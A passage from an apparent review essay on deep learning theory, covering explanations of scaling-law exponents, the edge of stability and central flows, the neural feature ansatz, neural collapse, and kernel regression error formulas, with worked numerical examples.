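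Liu and Gore expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models, so they left out the Chinchilla runs with the least data and, when fitting width and depth, the two smallest Pythia models. They therefore fitted three constants to six Pythia models, and they acknowledge that their evidence about width and depth is weaker than their evidence about time. Other exponents also fit the Chinchilla data. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the exponents for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

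### Does the optimiser change the exponent?

If the exponent comes from the training process, a different optimiser might change it. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compares Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, with plain gradient descent on small batches of examples. With plain gradient descent, the loss falls with an exponent of one-third in training time, but no single exponent describes the curves for Adam. This fits poorly with the Pythia result, because those models were trained with Adam. With the best settings for each amount of data, however, the loss falls with an exponent of one-third in the amount of data for both optimisers.

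*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found that the optimizer has a large effect on the scaling exponent in random-feature regression, a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. With a data spectrum like that of natural language, the exponent for model size was about 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to its effect on the model's predictions. At these exponents, a tenfold larger model would remove 24% of the avoidable loss with gradient descent and 51% with the natural gradient. Ramani and Jain leave open whether large language models behave this way, and mention recent evidence that the advantage may shrink with scale.

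*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) cites work on language models that uses a power law in which each optimiser has its own constant factor but all share the same exponents. A good fit would support the assumption of equal exponents only if separate exponents fit no better. The paper also cites a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which the exponent depended on the network's design.

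Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models often do badly because training fails to find good weights, even though good weights exist. With the best possible optimiser for each model size, the power law in model size might disappear. The usual scaling law may therefore partly describe how much easier large networks are to train.

### Why the exponent is the harder test

These explanations have little in common, but nearly all of them lead to a power law. One reason is that a power of a power is another power, so if the usable context grows as a power of the data, and the loss falls as a power of the usable context, then the loss falls as a power of the data. Overlapping directions, patches on a surface and ordinary sampling errors produce power laws just as easily. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* warns that the power-law form may be an artefact of fits that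 allow too few alternatives. A theory therefore gains little support from predicting a power law, just as theories of metabolism gain little from allowing Kleiber's exponent.

Predicting the exponent is a better test, provided that the theory cannot be adjusted afterwards to fit it. The surface theory can match almost any exponent with a suitable d, and the pattern theory can do so with a suitable a. Cagnetta and colleagues measure both of their quantities separately, and Liu and Gore have no quantity to adjust. Simon and colleagues call this kind of prediction a decisive test. They cite the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress, but do not think it passes the test robustly across realistic settings. That is fair, because the result covers two fairly small bodies of text. Simon and colleagues also say that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions, while Liu and Gore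 say they do.

The two most definite predictions of the exponent also differ. Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.14 to 0.19 for data, about half the other prediction of one-third. Liu and Gore suggest that both can be right, because the exponent depends on the text early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and moves to one-third once they are concentrated on a few. This explanation could be stretched to fit any result, but researchers can measure how concentrated a model's predictions are, so a theory that predicted when the exponent should change would be testable.

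Some of the disagreement may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss when comparing curves, without first subtracting a floor. The theories may also describe different limits on learning. Cagnetta and colleagues used networks that were large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of text limited them. Liu and Gore argue that large training runs are limited by the number of steps, not the amount of text, and that developers could lower the loss further by training on the same text again. If they are right, repeated passes over a large and varied text should keep reducing the loss at about the one-third rate. If the amount of text is the limit, the loss should level off, and only new text would reduce it further.

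## How was the edge of stability observed and then explained?

Researchers have made more progress explaining the edge of stability than explaining scaling laws. The edge of stability is a regularity in how gradient descent behaves when its steps seem too large. It concerns the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction.

### Why large steps should fail

Suppose the loss is ½Sx², where x is a single weight and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηS)x. Let η be 0.02. If S is 40, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.2. If S is 95, the factor is −0.9, so each step jumps across the minimum and lands slightly closer to it. If S is 105, the factor is −1.1, so each step lands farther out on the other side, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as when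 it started. The boundary between converging and diverging is S = 2/η, which is 100 here.

On a quadratic loss with many weights, the same thing happens separately in each direction of curvature, so training diverges if the curvature in even one direction is above the limit. For other losses, a standard result called the descent lemma guarantees that every step lowers the loss if the sharpness stays below 2/η, but it gives no guarantee above that value.

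### The measurements

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch training, which has no sampling noise because it computes each gradient from the whole training set. They first trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose throughout training without reaching the limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

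With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillations grew, as the quadratic calculation predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The loss began to fall again, unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

Cohen and colleagues found the same behaviour in eleven network designs with two kinds of loss, in a transformer trained on text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. In one of the image networks, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when they trained it with an approximation of infinitely small steps. To stay below the limit throughout training, this network would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, it finished in 329. Anyone who trains such a network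 at a practical speed will therefore reach the edge.

Cohen and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues had already published a table in 2018 in which the sharpness at the end of full-batch training was about 2/η. Stability only required the sharpness to be below 2/η, and nobody knew why it ended up so close to that limit. In 2020 Jastrzębski and colleagues conjectured most of the pattern from experiments with small random batches, but ran no full-batch experiments.

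As an empirical law, the edge of stability does well on the tests that Bode's rule failed. It has no fitted constants, because the learning rate alone fixes 2/η. It also held when Cohen and colleagues changed the training setup. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new limit. They also added momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. This raises the limit on a quadratic loss to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness in real networks stopped at that value. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit would be 380 rather than 200.

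The law has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically falls at the end of training. Wider networks sharpen less, and some never reach the limit. Whether lower sharpness makes a network generalise better is a separate question.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but the loss of a neural network does not. The effect of this is visible in a toy loss where the curvature in the x direction is itself a weight, s:

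loss = ½sx² − 50s

The second term makes gradient descent increase s, so it stands in for progressive sharpening. One step takes x to (1 − ηs)x and s to s + η(50 − ½x²). With η = 0.02 and a start at the limit, the two weights develop as follows:

| Step | Size of x | Curvature s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 110 |
| 17 | 10.9 | 115 |
| 22 | 32.8 | 99.6 |
| 26 | 7.7 | 73.1 |

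At first x is small and s rises by about 1 per step. Once s is above 100, x changes sign at every step and grows. When the size of x passes 10, ½x² exceeds 50 and s starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until s drops below 100, and then it shrinks. Once the size of x falls below 10, s rises again. The oscillation can lower s because the change in s depends on x², so the effects of positive and negative values of x add up instead of cancelling.

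Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same thing happens in general. In a real network the sharpness S depends on all the weights. If the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, the third-order term of the loss adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Writing y for the sharpness minus 2/η, they get

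x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures the strength of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of ∇S. In the toy loss, α is 50 and β is 1. When the steps are small, the equations become the predator-prey equations from ecology, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as the prey.

The other directions are hardly affected, and the loss continues to fall because the weights keep moving downhill in them. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a different algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

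This explanation is mechanistic and does not depend on the loss coming from a neural network. It assumes that α is positive, which means it assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it. It also assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time, whereas in practice several usually are.

### A smooth path through the oscillations

When several directions are unstable, their oscillations affect one another and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to predict each oscillation and worked out the average path. Over a short time x averages to zero, but x² averages to some positive value σ². Averaging the gradient in the same way gives, for one unstable direction,

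dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where w stands for all the weights, L is the loss and t counts steps. They call this smooth path the central flow. The first term alone is gradient flow, the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent. The second term is a penalty on sharpness.

They found σ² by using the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value of σ², 2α/β, holds the sharpness there. In the toy loss this value is 100, which gives a typical x of 10, the size at which s neither rises nor falls. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and only gradient flow remains. With several unstable directions, a matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely.

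The central flow therefore assumes that the sharpness stops at 2/η, and self-stabilisation is needed to explain why it does. But nobody fits σ² to the measured oscillations, so comparing it with them is a fair test. The loss along the central flow also provably never rises. The actual weights bounce between the walls of a valley, where the loss is on average σ²/η higher than on the floor. This bouncing makes the loss jump in the short term, while the flow lowers it over the long term.

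Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with full-batch training in six kinds of network, including transformers and convolutional networks, using part of CIFAR-10 for the image networks and an artificial sorting task for the others. In one image transformer, the first direction reached the limit near step 2,900 and a second near step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow but moved steadily away from gradient flow. Although each oscillation looked erratic, the central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations when three directions were unstable. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the individual oscillations are data and their variance is the phenomenon.

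The approximation gets worse as the learning rate rises. A very large learning rate can make real training diverge midway, which never happens in the central flow. Large spikes and network components with abrupt changes of slope also cause errors, and the flow is often less accurate with cross-entropy loss. Simulating the flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could test it only on small networks. They expect it to hold for larger ones but have not tested this.

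Their derivation was informal. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found a limit in which the central flow should become exact. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley, h slopes along its floor, and ε is small. The weights oscillate from step to step, self-stabilisation takes around 1/√ε steps (about 100 if ε is 0.0001), and movement along the valley takes around 1/ε steps (about 10,000). As ε shrinks, gradient descent approaches the central flow, with a leading error proportional to √ε.

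The justification for the central flow is of the same kind as physicists have for the ideal gas law, but it is less secure. Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He also has to assume that the sharpness never exceeds 2/η along the limiting path, and notes that for some artificial losses this assumption is false and the central flow fails.

The central flow also fails to capture how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and swings back when training first reaches the edge, because it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillation. This reproduced the overshoot in a convolutional network, though not every detail of the swings. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and describes the rod's motion as a smooth path.

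Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, showed that rod flow and central flow differ mainly in how much they average. Rod flow averages over the jumps from one step to the next, while central flow also averages over the slower swings of self-stabilisation. They derived versions of both for the Adam optimiser and found that these followed real training from the stable period into the edge of stability.

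### Why does sharpness rise at all?

The earlier toy network with two weights, whose loss is (2ab − 6)², gives a partial answer. If a and b start equal, they stay equal. When both are 0.5, the sharpness is 22. It falls to 12 as they grow, then rises to 48 at the solution, ab = 3. The output changes with a at a rate proportional to b, and with b at a rate proportional to a, so it becomes more sensitive to both weights as they grow.

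Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in several simple models. Simon and colleagues cite proofs for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes similar results for regression models with second-order terms. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) adds a proof for a very small nonlinear classifier, but only for certain starting weights and learning rates.

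None of these is a theory of realistic networks. Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening theoretically unexplained, and Simon and colleagues say that no quantitative explanation has yet been found for realistic nonlinear networks. Such a theory would have to reproduce the trends reported in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), where sharpening is stronger with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches.

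*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) objects that earlier accounts explain only what happens near the edge, not why training gets there from an arbitrary start. It proposes studying a function of two successive positions, w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

This function is flat in every direction only where gradient descent is at rest or alternates between two points. On the loss ½Sx², gradient descent alternates between x and −x exactly when S = 2/η. The function therefore shows what is special about 2/η, and Regis and Chewi derive both of their flows from it. But the location of the boundary is not enough to calculate how fast a particular network will approach it.

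### Small batches and language models

Developers rarely use full-batch training. They usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness does not always settle under SGD. When it did, they could not predict its value from the learning rate and batch size, though smaller batches led to lower sharpness.

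A simple case shows why small batches can be less stable. Suppose two training examples have losses with curvatures of 170 and 10 around the same minimum. The average curvature is 90, so full-batch training with η = 0.02 is stable and multiplies the error by −0.8 at each step. SGD with one example at a time multiplies it by −2.4 or 0.8, so one step on each example makes the error 1.92 times as large. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size can only lower the stability limit near a minimum, and finds that the limit for moderate batches is already close to the full-batch one.

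The 2/η rule may still hold for a different measure of curvature. In 2024 Andreyev and Beneventano defined batch sharpness, the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. They found it hovers around 2/η, while the ordinary sharpness stays lower. Cai, Huang and colleagues note in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) that most of those experiments used image networks and plain SGD.

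Momentum raises the full-batch sharpness limit from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that with small batches, momentum instead lowers the level at which batch sharpness settles, to about 2(1 − β)/η. With β = 0.9, the two values differ by a factor of 19.

No one has yet derived a central flow for SGD. Cohen and colleagues are not sure one exists, because with random batches there may be no single smooth path for the weights to oscillate around.

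Progressive sharpening also seems to occur in large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) used a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute, and applied it to saved versions of OLMo-2, a public 7-billion-parameter model. The measure fell early in training and then rose through the remaining stages. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) used another substitute, which measures how much small random changes to a model's weights alter its predictions. This rose during the training of five language models, and lowering the learning rate made it rise further, much as in the full-batch experiment of 2021.

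A rise in sharpness does not show that a model has reached the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues tested directly for the edge in language models with up to 787 million parameters. They approximated the loss as a quadratic at various points in training and simulated further steps on the approximation. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so training was close to the stability limit.

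They first had to remove the directions of negative curvature, in which the loss bends downwards. If the curvature in such a direction is −c, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the quadratic's stationary point by 1 + ηc, so training on the quadratic diverges at any learning rate. They found negative curvature in all their language-model runs, yet real training remained stable. Self-stabilisation does not explain this, since it concerns directions where the curvature is positive and too large.

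Most of the runs were at the edge for much of training. They were not at the edge when the batch size was below a threshold, or when the learning rate became small enough, as it often does late in training. A model can therefore spend most of its training at the edge and finish well inside the stable region.

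## What can be done with rules about learned features that are only roughly true?

The edge of stability concerns how a network's weights move during training, but it doesn't explain which features the network learns to pick out of its inputs. A feature can be a single input, such as one pixel, or a quantity that a layer computes from many inputs. Researchers have extensively studied two regularities in the features of trained networks, the neural feature ansatz and neural collapse. Both are only roughly true, and theorists can only partly explain each.

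### The neural feature ansatz

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has learned to output x₁², so the second input is irrelevant. Its first layer multiplies the inputs by a matrix W, which has a row for each unit and a column for each input. If there are three units with rows (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), then, with a semicolon between the rows of the result,

WᵀW = [6, 0; 0, 0]

The 6 is the total squared weight on x₁ (4 + 1 + 1), and the last 0 is the total squared weight on x₂. The other two entries are zero because no unit uses both inputs.

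The ansatz relates WᵀW to the input gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input. Here the gradient is (2x₁, 0). Its outer product with itself is the matrix of products of each entry with every entry, [4x₁², 0; 0, 0]. If the training examples have x₁ = 1, 2 and 3, the average outer product is [18.7, 0; 0, 0], which is 3.1 times WᵀW.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these two matrices are proportional in every trained network of this type. The same should hold in later layers, with the layer's own inputs in place of the network's. The example above is an easy case, because any sensible rule would put no weight on x₂. When both inputs matter, the ansatz also predicts their relative weights. If the average squared gradient is nine times as large for x₁ as for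 x₂, the total squared weight should be too.

To test this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. At 0.85, one matrix accounts for 72% of the variation in the other. They had first subtracted each layer's random starting weights, so this figure describes only what training added. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

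They also used the ansatz to find out what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy, but both matrices had their largest entries at the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%, to slightly above chance.

Proportionality sometimes holds only after one raises the gradient matrix to a power. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with networks that have only linear layers. Suppose such a network must multiply one input by 4 and another by 1. Two equally strong layers would each multiply them by 2 and 1, so the squared weights in the first layer are 4 and 1, while the squared gradients are 16 and 1. Taking the square root of the gradient matrix makes the two match. With three layers,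 one needs the cube root. The ansatz therefore has an adjustable exponent, and its best value depends on the network's design.

### Recursive feature machines

One can compute the gradient matrix for any predictor with smooth outputs, even one that has no layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to add feature learning to kernel regression, which normally compares examples by a fixed measure of similarity. In their algorithm, the recursive feature machine, the similarity of two examples x and z falls exponentially with a distance given by

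distance² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance. The algorithm fits a kernel predictor, computes the average outer product of its input gradients, replaces M with the result, and fits again.

In the two-input case, the examples (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same correct answer. In the first round they are 3 units apart, so their similarity is e⁻³, or 0.05. The fitted predictor varies mostly with x₁, so the new M has a much larger entry for x₁ than for x₂. If M becomes [1, 0; 0, 0.01], the distance shrinks to 0.3 and the similarity rises to 0.74. The next predictor can then use either example to help predict the other's answer.

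On the 121 tabular tasks, the recursive feature machine averaged 85.4% accuracy and took 40 minutes, while neural networks averaged 79.4% and took 5 hours. Ordinary kernel regression, which learns no features, averaged 83.8%. The kernel therefore accounted for 4.4 percentage points of the 6-point lead over neural networks, and reweighting the inputs added only 1.6.

The learned features are better evidence that the algorithm imitates networks. On 12 tasks with faces, the main direction of M correlated above 0.99 with the main direction of WᵀW in a network's first layer. But the algorithm only reweights the inputs, so it has no counterpart to the features learned in later layers.

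### Why the ansatz holds, and where it fails

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz in several special cases. In the simplest case, only the first layer learns, its weights start at zero, and there is one training example, x. Each training step adds a multiple of x to every row of W, so the rows remain multiples of x. The output depends on the input only through those rows, so the input gradient is also a multiple of x, and both matrices are multiples of xxᵀ. With many examples, the rows become mixtures of the examples, so this argument no longer works.

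Boix-Adsera and colleagues started from the end of training instead. They assume weight decay, a common addition to the loss of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. Once training has converged, this pull exactly balances the pull of the data. Multiplying both sides of the balance by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ℓ)hᵀ

where h is the layer's input for one example and ∇ℓ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to h. They call this the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT. As a check, take a model that predicts wx, with one example x = 1 whose right answer is 2, a loss of ½(w − 2)², and λ = 1. With weight decay the best weight is w = 1. The loss then changes with the input at a rate of (w − 2)w = −1, so the right-hand side is 1, which equals w².

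FACT has no exponent to adjust. In five-layer image networks, it generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did at the end of training. But its correlation with the weights stays low for most of training and rises sharply near the end. It also requires weight decay.

The two rules usually agree, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest why. For a common type of kernel, the gradient matrix and a version of the FACT matrix are both sums over pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in how much weight each pair gets, and both weights grow as the two examples become more alike. On a task in arithmetic modulo 61, a straight line fitted to one set of weights against the other accounted for 98.7% of the variation. This explains the agreement well for recursive feature machines but is only an analogy for neural networks.

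They also built a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. A small network with four inputs has to learn 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly all its training inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), and about one in 100,000 is a random combination of 0s, 1s and 2s. At (1, 1, 0, 0) the input gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the first two inputs account for almost all of the average gradient matrix. But fitting the rare examples requires a coefficient for x₃x₄ 50 times that of x₁x₂, so most of the network's weight goes to the last two inputs. After training, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the gradient matrix was below 0.068, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. For FACT it was 0.994. Few real datasets are this lopsided, but a milder version of the problem could arise wherever some inputs matter only in rare examples.

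Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, found a different fault, which affects networks with several outputs. Suppose a network predicts a person's height in metres and weight in kilograms. If its developer switches the height to centimetres and adjusts the loss to compensate, the first layer can stay the same. But the gradient for height becomes 100 times as large, so its contribution to the gradient matrix becomes 10,000 times as large. In general, the ansatz can't hold in both units. Ziyin and colleagues avoid this by using gradients of the loss, which do not depend on the units.

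Ziyin and colleagues explain the rule by a balance between noise and weight decay. Training on small random batches adds noise, which stretches a layer's features most in the directions where the gradients vary most. Weight decay shrinks the features again. If the two effects balance at the end of training, the features, gradients and weights should all be largest in the same directions. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design or the loss, but the full balance is hard to reach because updates from small batches never stop varying. The alignment was strong in the last layers of an image network and usually weaker in earlier layers. Where the alignment fails, they predict power laws between the feature, gradient and weight matrices. They found these in a small language model, but they can't yet predict the exponent for a given layer.

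### Neural collapse

The second regularity concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. In an image classifier, the last hidden layer turns each image into a list of features, and a final linear step uses them to compute a score for each class. Developers often continue training after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the network assigns higher probabilities to the correct classes.

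*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured what happens in this late phase. The features of all the training images in a class converge to the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach a regular simplex, in which all have the same length and every pair forms the same angle. For three classes this is an equilateral triangle, and for four it is a regular tetrahedron. The final layer's weights for each class line up with the class mean, and the network comes to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

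The number of classes, C, determines the angle. Take C vectors of length 1 that add up to zero. The squared length of their sum consists of C squared lengths and C(C − 1) products of different vectors, so

0 = C + C(C − 1) cos θ

and cos θ = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. No ten vectors can be farther apart on average, since a lower average cosine would make the squared length of the sum negative.

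Like the edge of stability, neural collapse gives a numerical prediction with no fitted parameters. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models, with three network designs on seven image datasets, and the cosines approached the predicted value for each number of classes. They used the same number of training images for every class. Neural collapse is also a matter of degree, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, and begins before the network classifies every training image correctly.

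### A derivation that leaves out most of the network

In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) explained neural collapse with a model that keeps only the final step of the network. They treated the features of each training image as free variables, as if training could set them directly. They minimised the usual classification loss plus penalties on the squared sizes of the features and the final weights.

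Each class gathers at a point because differences between the features of its images add to the penalty on the features without reducing the average loss. If we hold the final weights fixed and replace each image's features with its class average, the average classification loss cannot rise, because the loss is convex in the features. The penalty falls unless the features within each class were already equal. Any part of the features that all classes share also adds to the penalty without helping to tell the classes apart, so the class means centre on zero.

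For classes of equal size, Zhu and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many features as classes, the loss is lowest only when the class means form a regular simplex. They also prove that if there are more features than classes, every other point with zero slope has a direction that leads downwards, so training has no other valleys to get stuck in. Collapse should therefore not depend on a particular optimiser, and in their experiments it occurred with three quite different ones.

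The model has no inputs, so it cannot assign features to a new image. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), which used the same simplification earlier, says such a model "has no hope of generalizing to a test set". The simplification also assumes that the missing layers are flexible enough to put the features anywhere. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training real networks on images with random labels, and neural collapse still occurred. Later work has tried to put the missing layers back. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality claim to two standard designs, but a proof of optimality alone would not show that training reaches the optimum.

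Neural collapse may have the same cause as the ansatz. Ziyin and colleagues prove that in a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, neural collapse is equivalent to their alignment of features, gradients and weights. The proof assumes that the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs vary equally in all directions. The same condition turns their rule about gradients and weights into the ansatz. Both regularities concern one network at a time, so neither shows whether different models learn similar features.

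### Does collapse help with new data?

The experiment with random labels supports Zhu and colleagues' derivation, but it also shows that a network can collapse without learning anything useful for new images. Papyan and colleagues claimed that neural collapse improves generalisation. In 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when the training error first reached zero. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because they chose each learning rate for its test error at the end of training, which favours the later measurement. Accuracy fell by 1.0 and 2.7 points in two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the largest dataset.

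Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how widely features spread within each class, for both training and test images. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the spread of the training features shrank towards zero, but the test features remained scattered. With 50,000 training images instead of 12,500, the test features clustered more tightly and the training features less tightly. They stopped these runs at a fixed training loss, and expect the training features to collapse in every case if training continues long enough.

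They also argue that collapse on the training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. A network could map every training image to its class mean and still classify new images at random. A network trained on each example at most once can generalise well without fitting its training data closely enough to collapse. Developers often train language models this way, so neural collapse may have little to do with how those models generalise.

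Collapse can even do harm when developers reuse a network for another task. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects, then retrained it to recognise eight specific kinds, such as cats and trucks. Versions that had collapsed more in the first stage did worse in the second. In the extreme case, where all animals gathered at one point and all objects at another, the features would no longer distinguish a cat from a frog. With five kinds in each group, no classifier using those features could be right more than 20% of the time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still repeats the older claim that neural collapse "can improve generalization".

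### Uses that came before an explanation

Papyan and colleagues could not explain why features gather at their class means or why the means form a simplex. But they proved that if both are true, the final classifier with the widest margin between classes must have weights that line up with the class means, and must assign each input to the class with the nearest mean. This left two regularities to explain instead of four, and gave theorists such as Zhu and colleagues a precise result to derive.

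The regularity also suggested a way to save memory. If the final weights always end up as a simplex, developers can set them to a simplex at the start and leave them there. Zhu and colleagues did this and also cut the number of features to the number of classes, which in one standard image network meant going from 512 to ten. This reduced the network's memory use by over 20% without making it generalise worse. The measured regularity is enough to justify fixing the weights, but the theorem helps to justify using so few features.

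The ansatz led to the recursive feature machine in 2022, before Ziyin and colleagues or Boix-Adsera and colleagues offered their explanations. The algorithm could work without the ansatz being exactly right, just as engineers could keep Carnot's advice after physicists replaced his theory of heat. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the algorithm with the FACT matrix instead of the gradient matrix, its average accuracy on tabular data was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the original. If a different rule works equally well, the algorithm's success is not much evidence for the ansatz.

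People who use a recursive feature machine can check its predictions on test data, whether or not the ansatz is true of neural networks. Using the gradient matrix to find out what a network has learned is riskier. In the lipstick case, replacing the eyes confirmed the result. In the network with four inputs, someone reading the gradient matrix would conclude that x₁ and x₂ matter most, and a test on typical examples would seem to confirm it. The mistake would show up only in the weights or in a test on the rare examples.

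## Why do theories with false assumptions predict real training?

The neural feature ansatz began as a guess without a derivation. Other theories of deep learning do have derivations, but they start from assumptions that are false of real networks or real data. Three of these theories still give useful numbers. One predicts the test error of kernel regression by treating quantities computed from photographs as independent random numbers. Another predicts how learning-rate schedules affect a language model by assuming that its loss is bowl-shaped. The third sets the learning rates of ordinary networks by assuming that the networks are infinitely wide.

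False assumptions can lead to true predictions for several reasons. The details they get wrong may average out, as the shapes of molecules do in the pressure of a thin gas. The prediction may depend only on a property that the real system and the imagined one share, much as Carnot's argument about coupled engines didn't depend on what heat was. Or researchers may have tried many theories and published the ones that happened to match real training.

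If a theory works because the details it ignores average out, its predictions should become more accurate as the system becomes larger or more varied. If it works because the system it assumes shares a property with the real one, it should fail where that property is absent. If the match was luck, the next prediction will probably fail.

### A formula for the error of kernel regression

In the kernel regression that describes very wide networks, two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the weights would alter the network's output for both.

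Every kernel, or measure of similarity, has its own components, which are functions φ₁, φ₂, … that are uncorrelated over the data. Each φᵢ has a strength λᵢ (formally, the φᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues). Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn stronger components. The target, which is the function to be learned, is a sum of components with coefficients vᵢ, and vᵢ² is its power in component i.

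Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived equivalent formulas for the average test error. Let n be the number of training examples, ε² the variance of the noise in the answers, and δ a ridge penalty, which discourages the predictor from fitting every example exactly. Then

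n = Σ Lᵢ + δ/κ, with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

test error = E₀ × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²), with E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²)

The first equation determines the threshold κ. Regression learns components much stronger than κ and misses those much weaker. The learnability Lᵢ is the share of component i that the average prediction captures. E₀ is the factor by which chance variation in the training sample increases the error.

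Suppose there are ten components of strength 1, five examples, no noise and no ridge penalty, and the target has a total power of 1. The first equation becomes 5 = 10/(1 + κ), so κ is 1 and every learnability is 0.5. E₀ is 5/(5 − 2.5) = 2, and the test error is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, half of the target's power. Canatar and colleagues' simpler formula for N components of equal strength, 1 − n/N, also gives 0.5.

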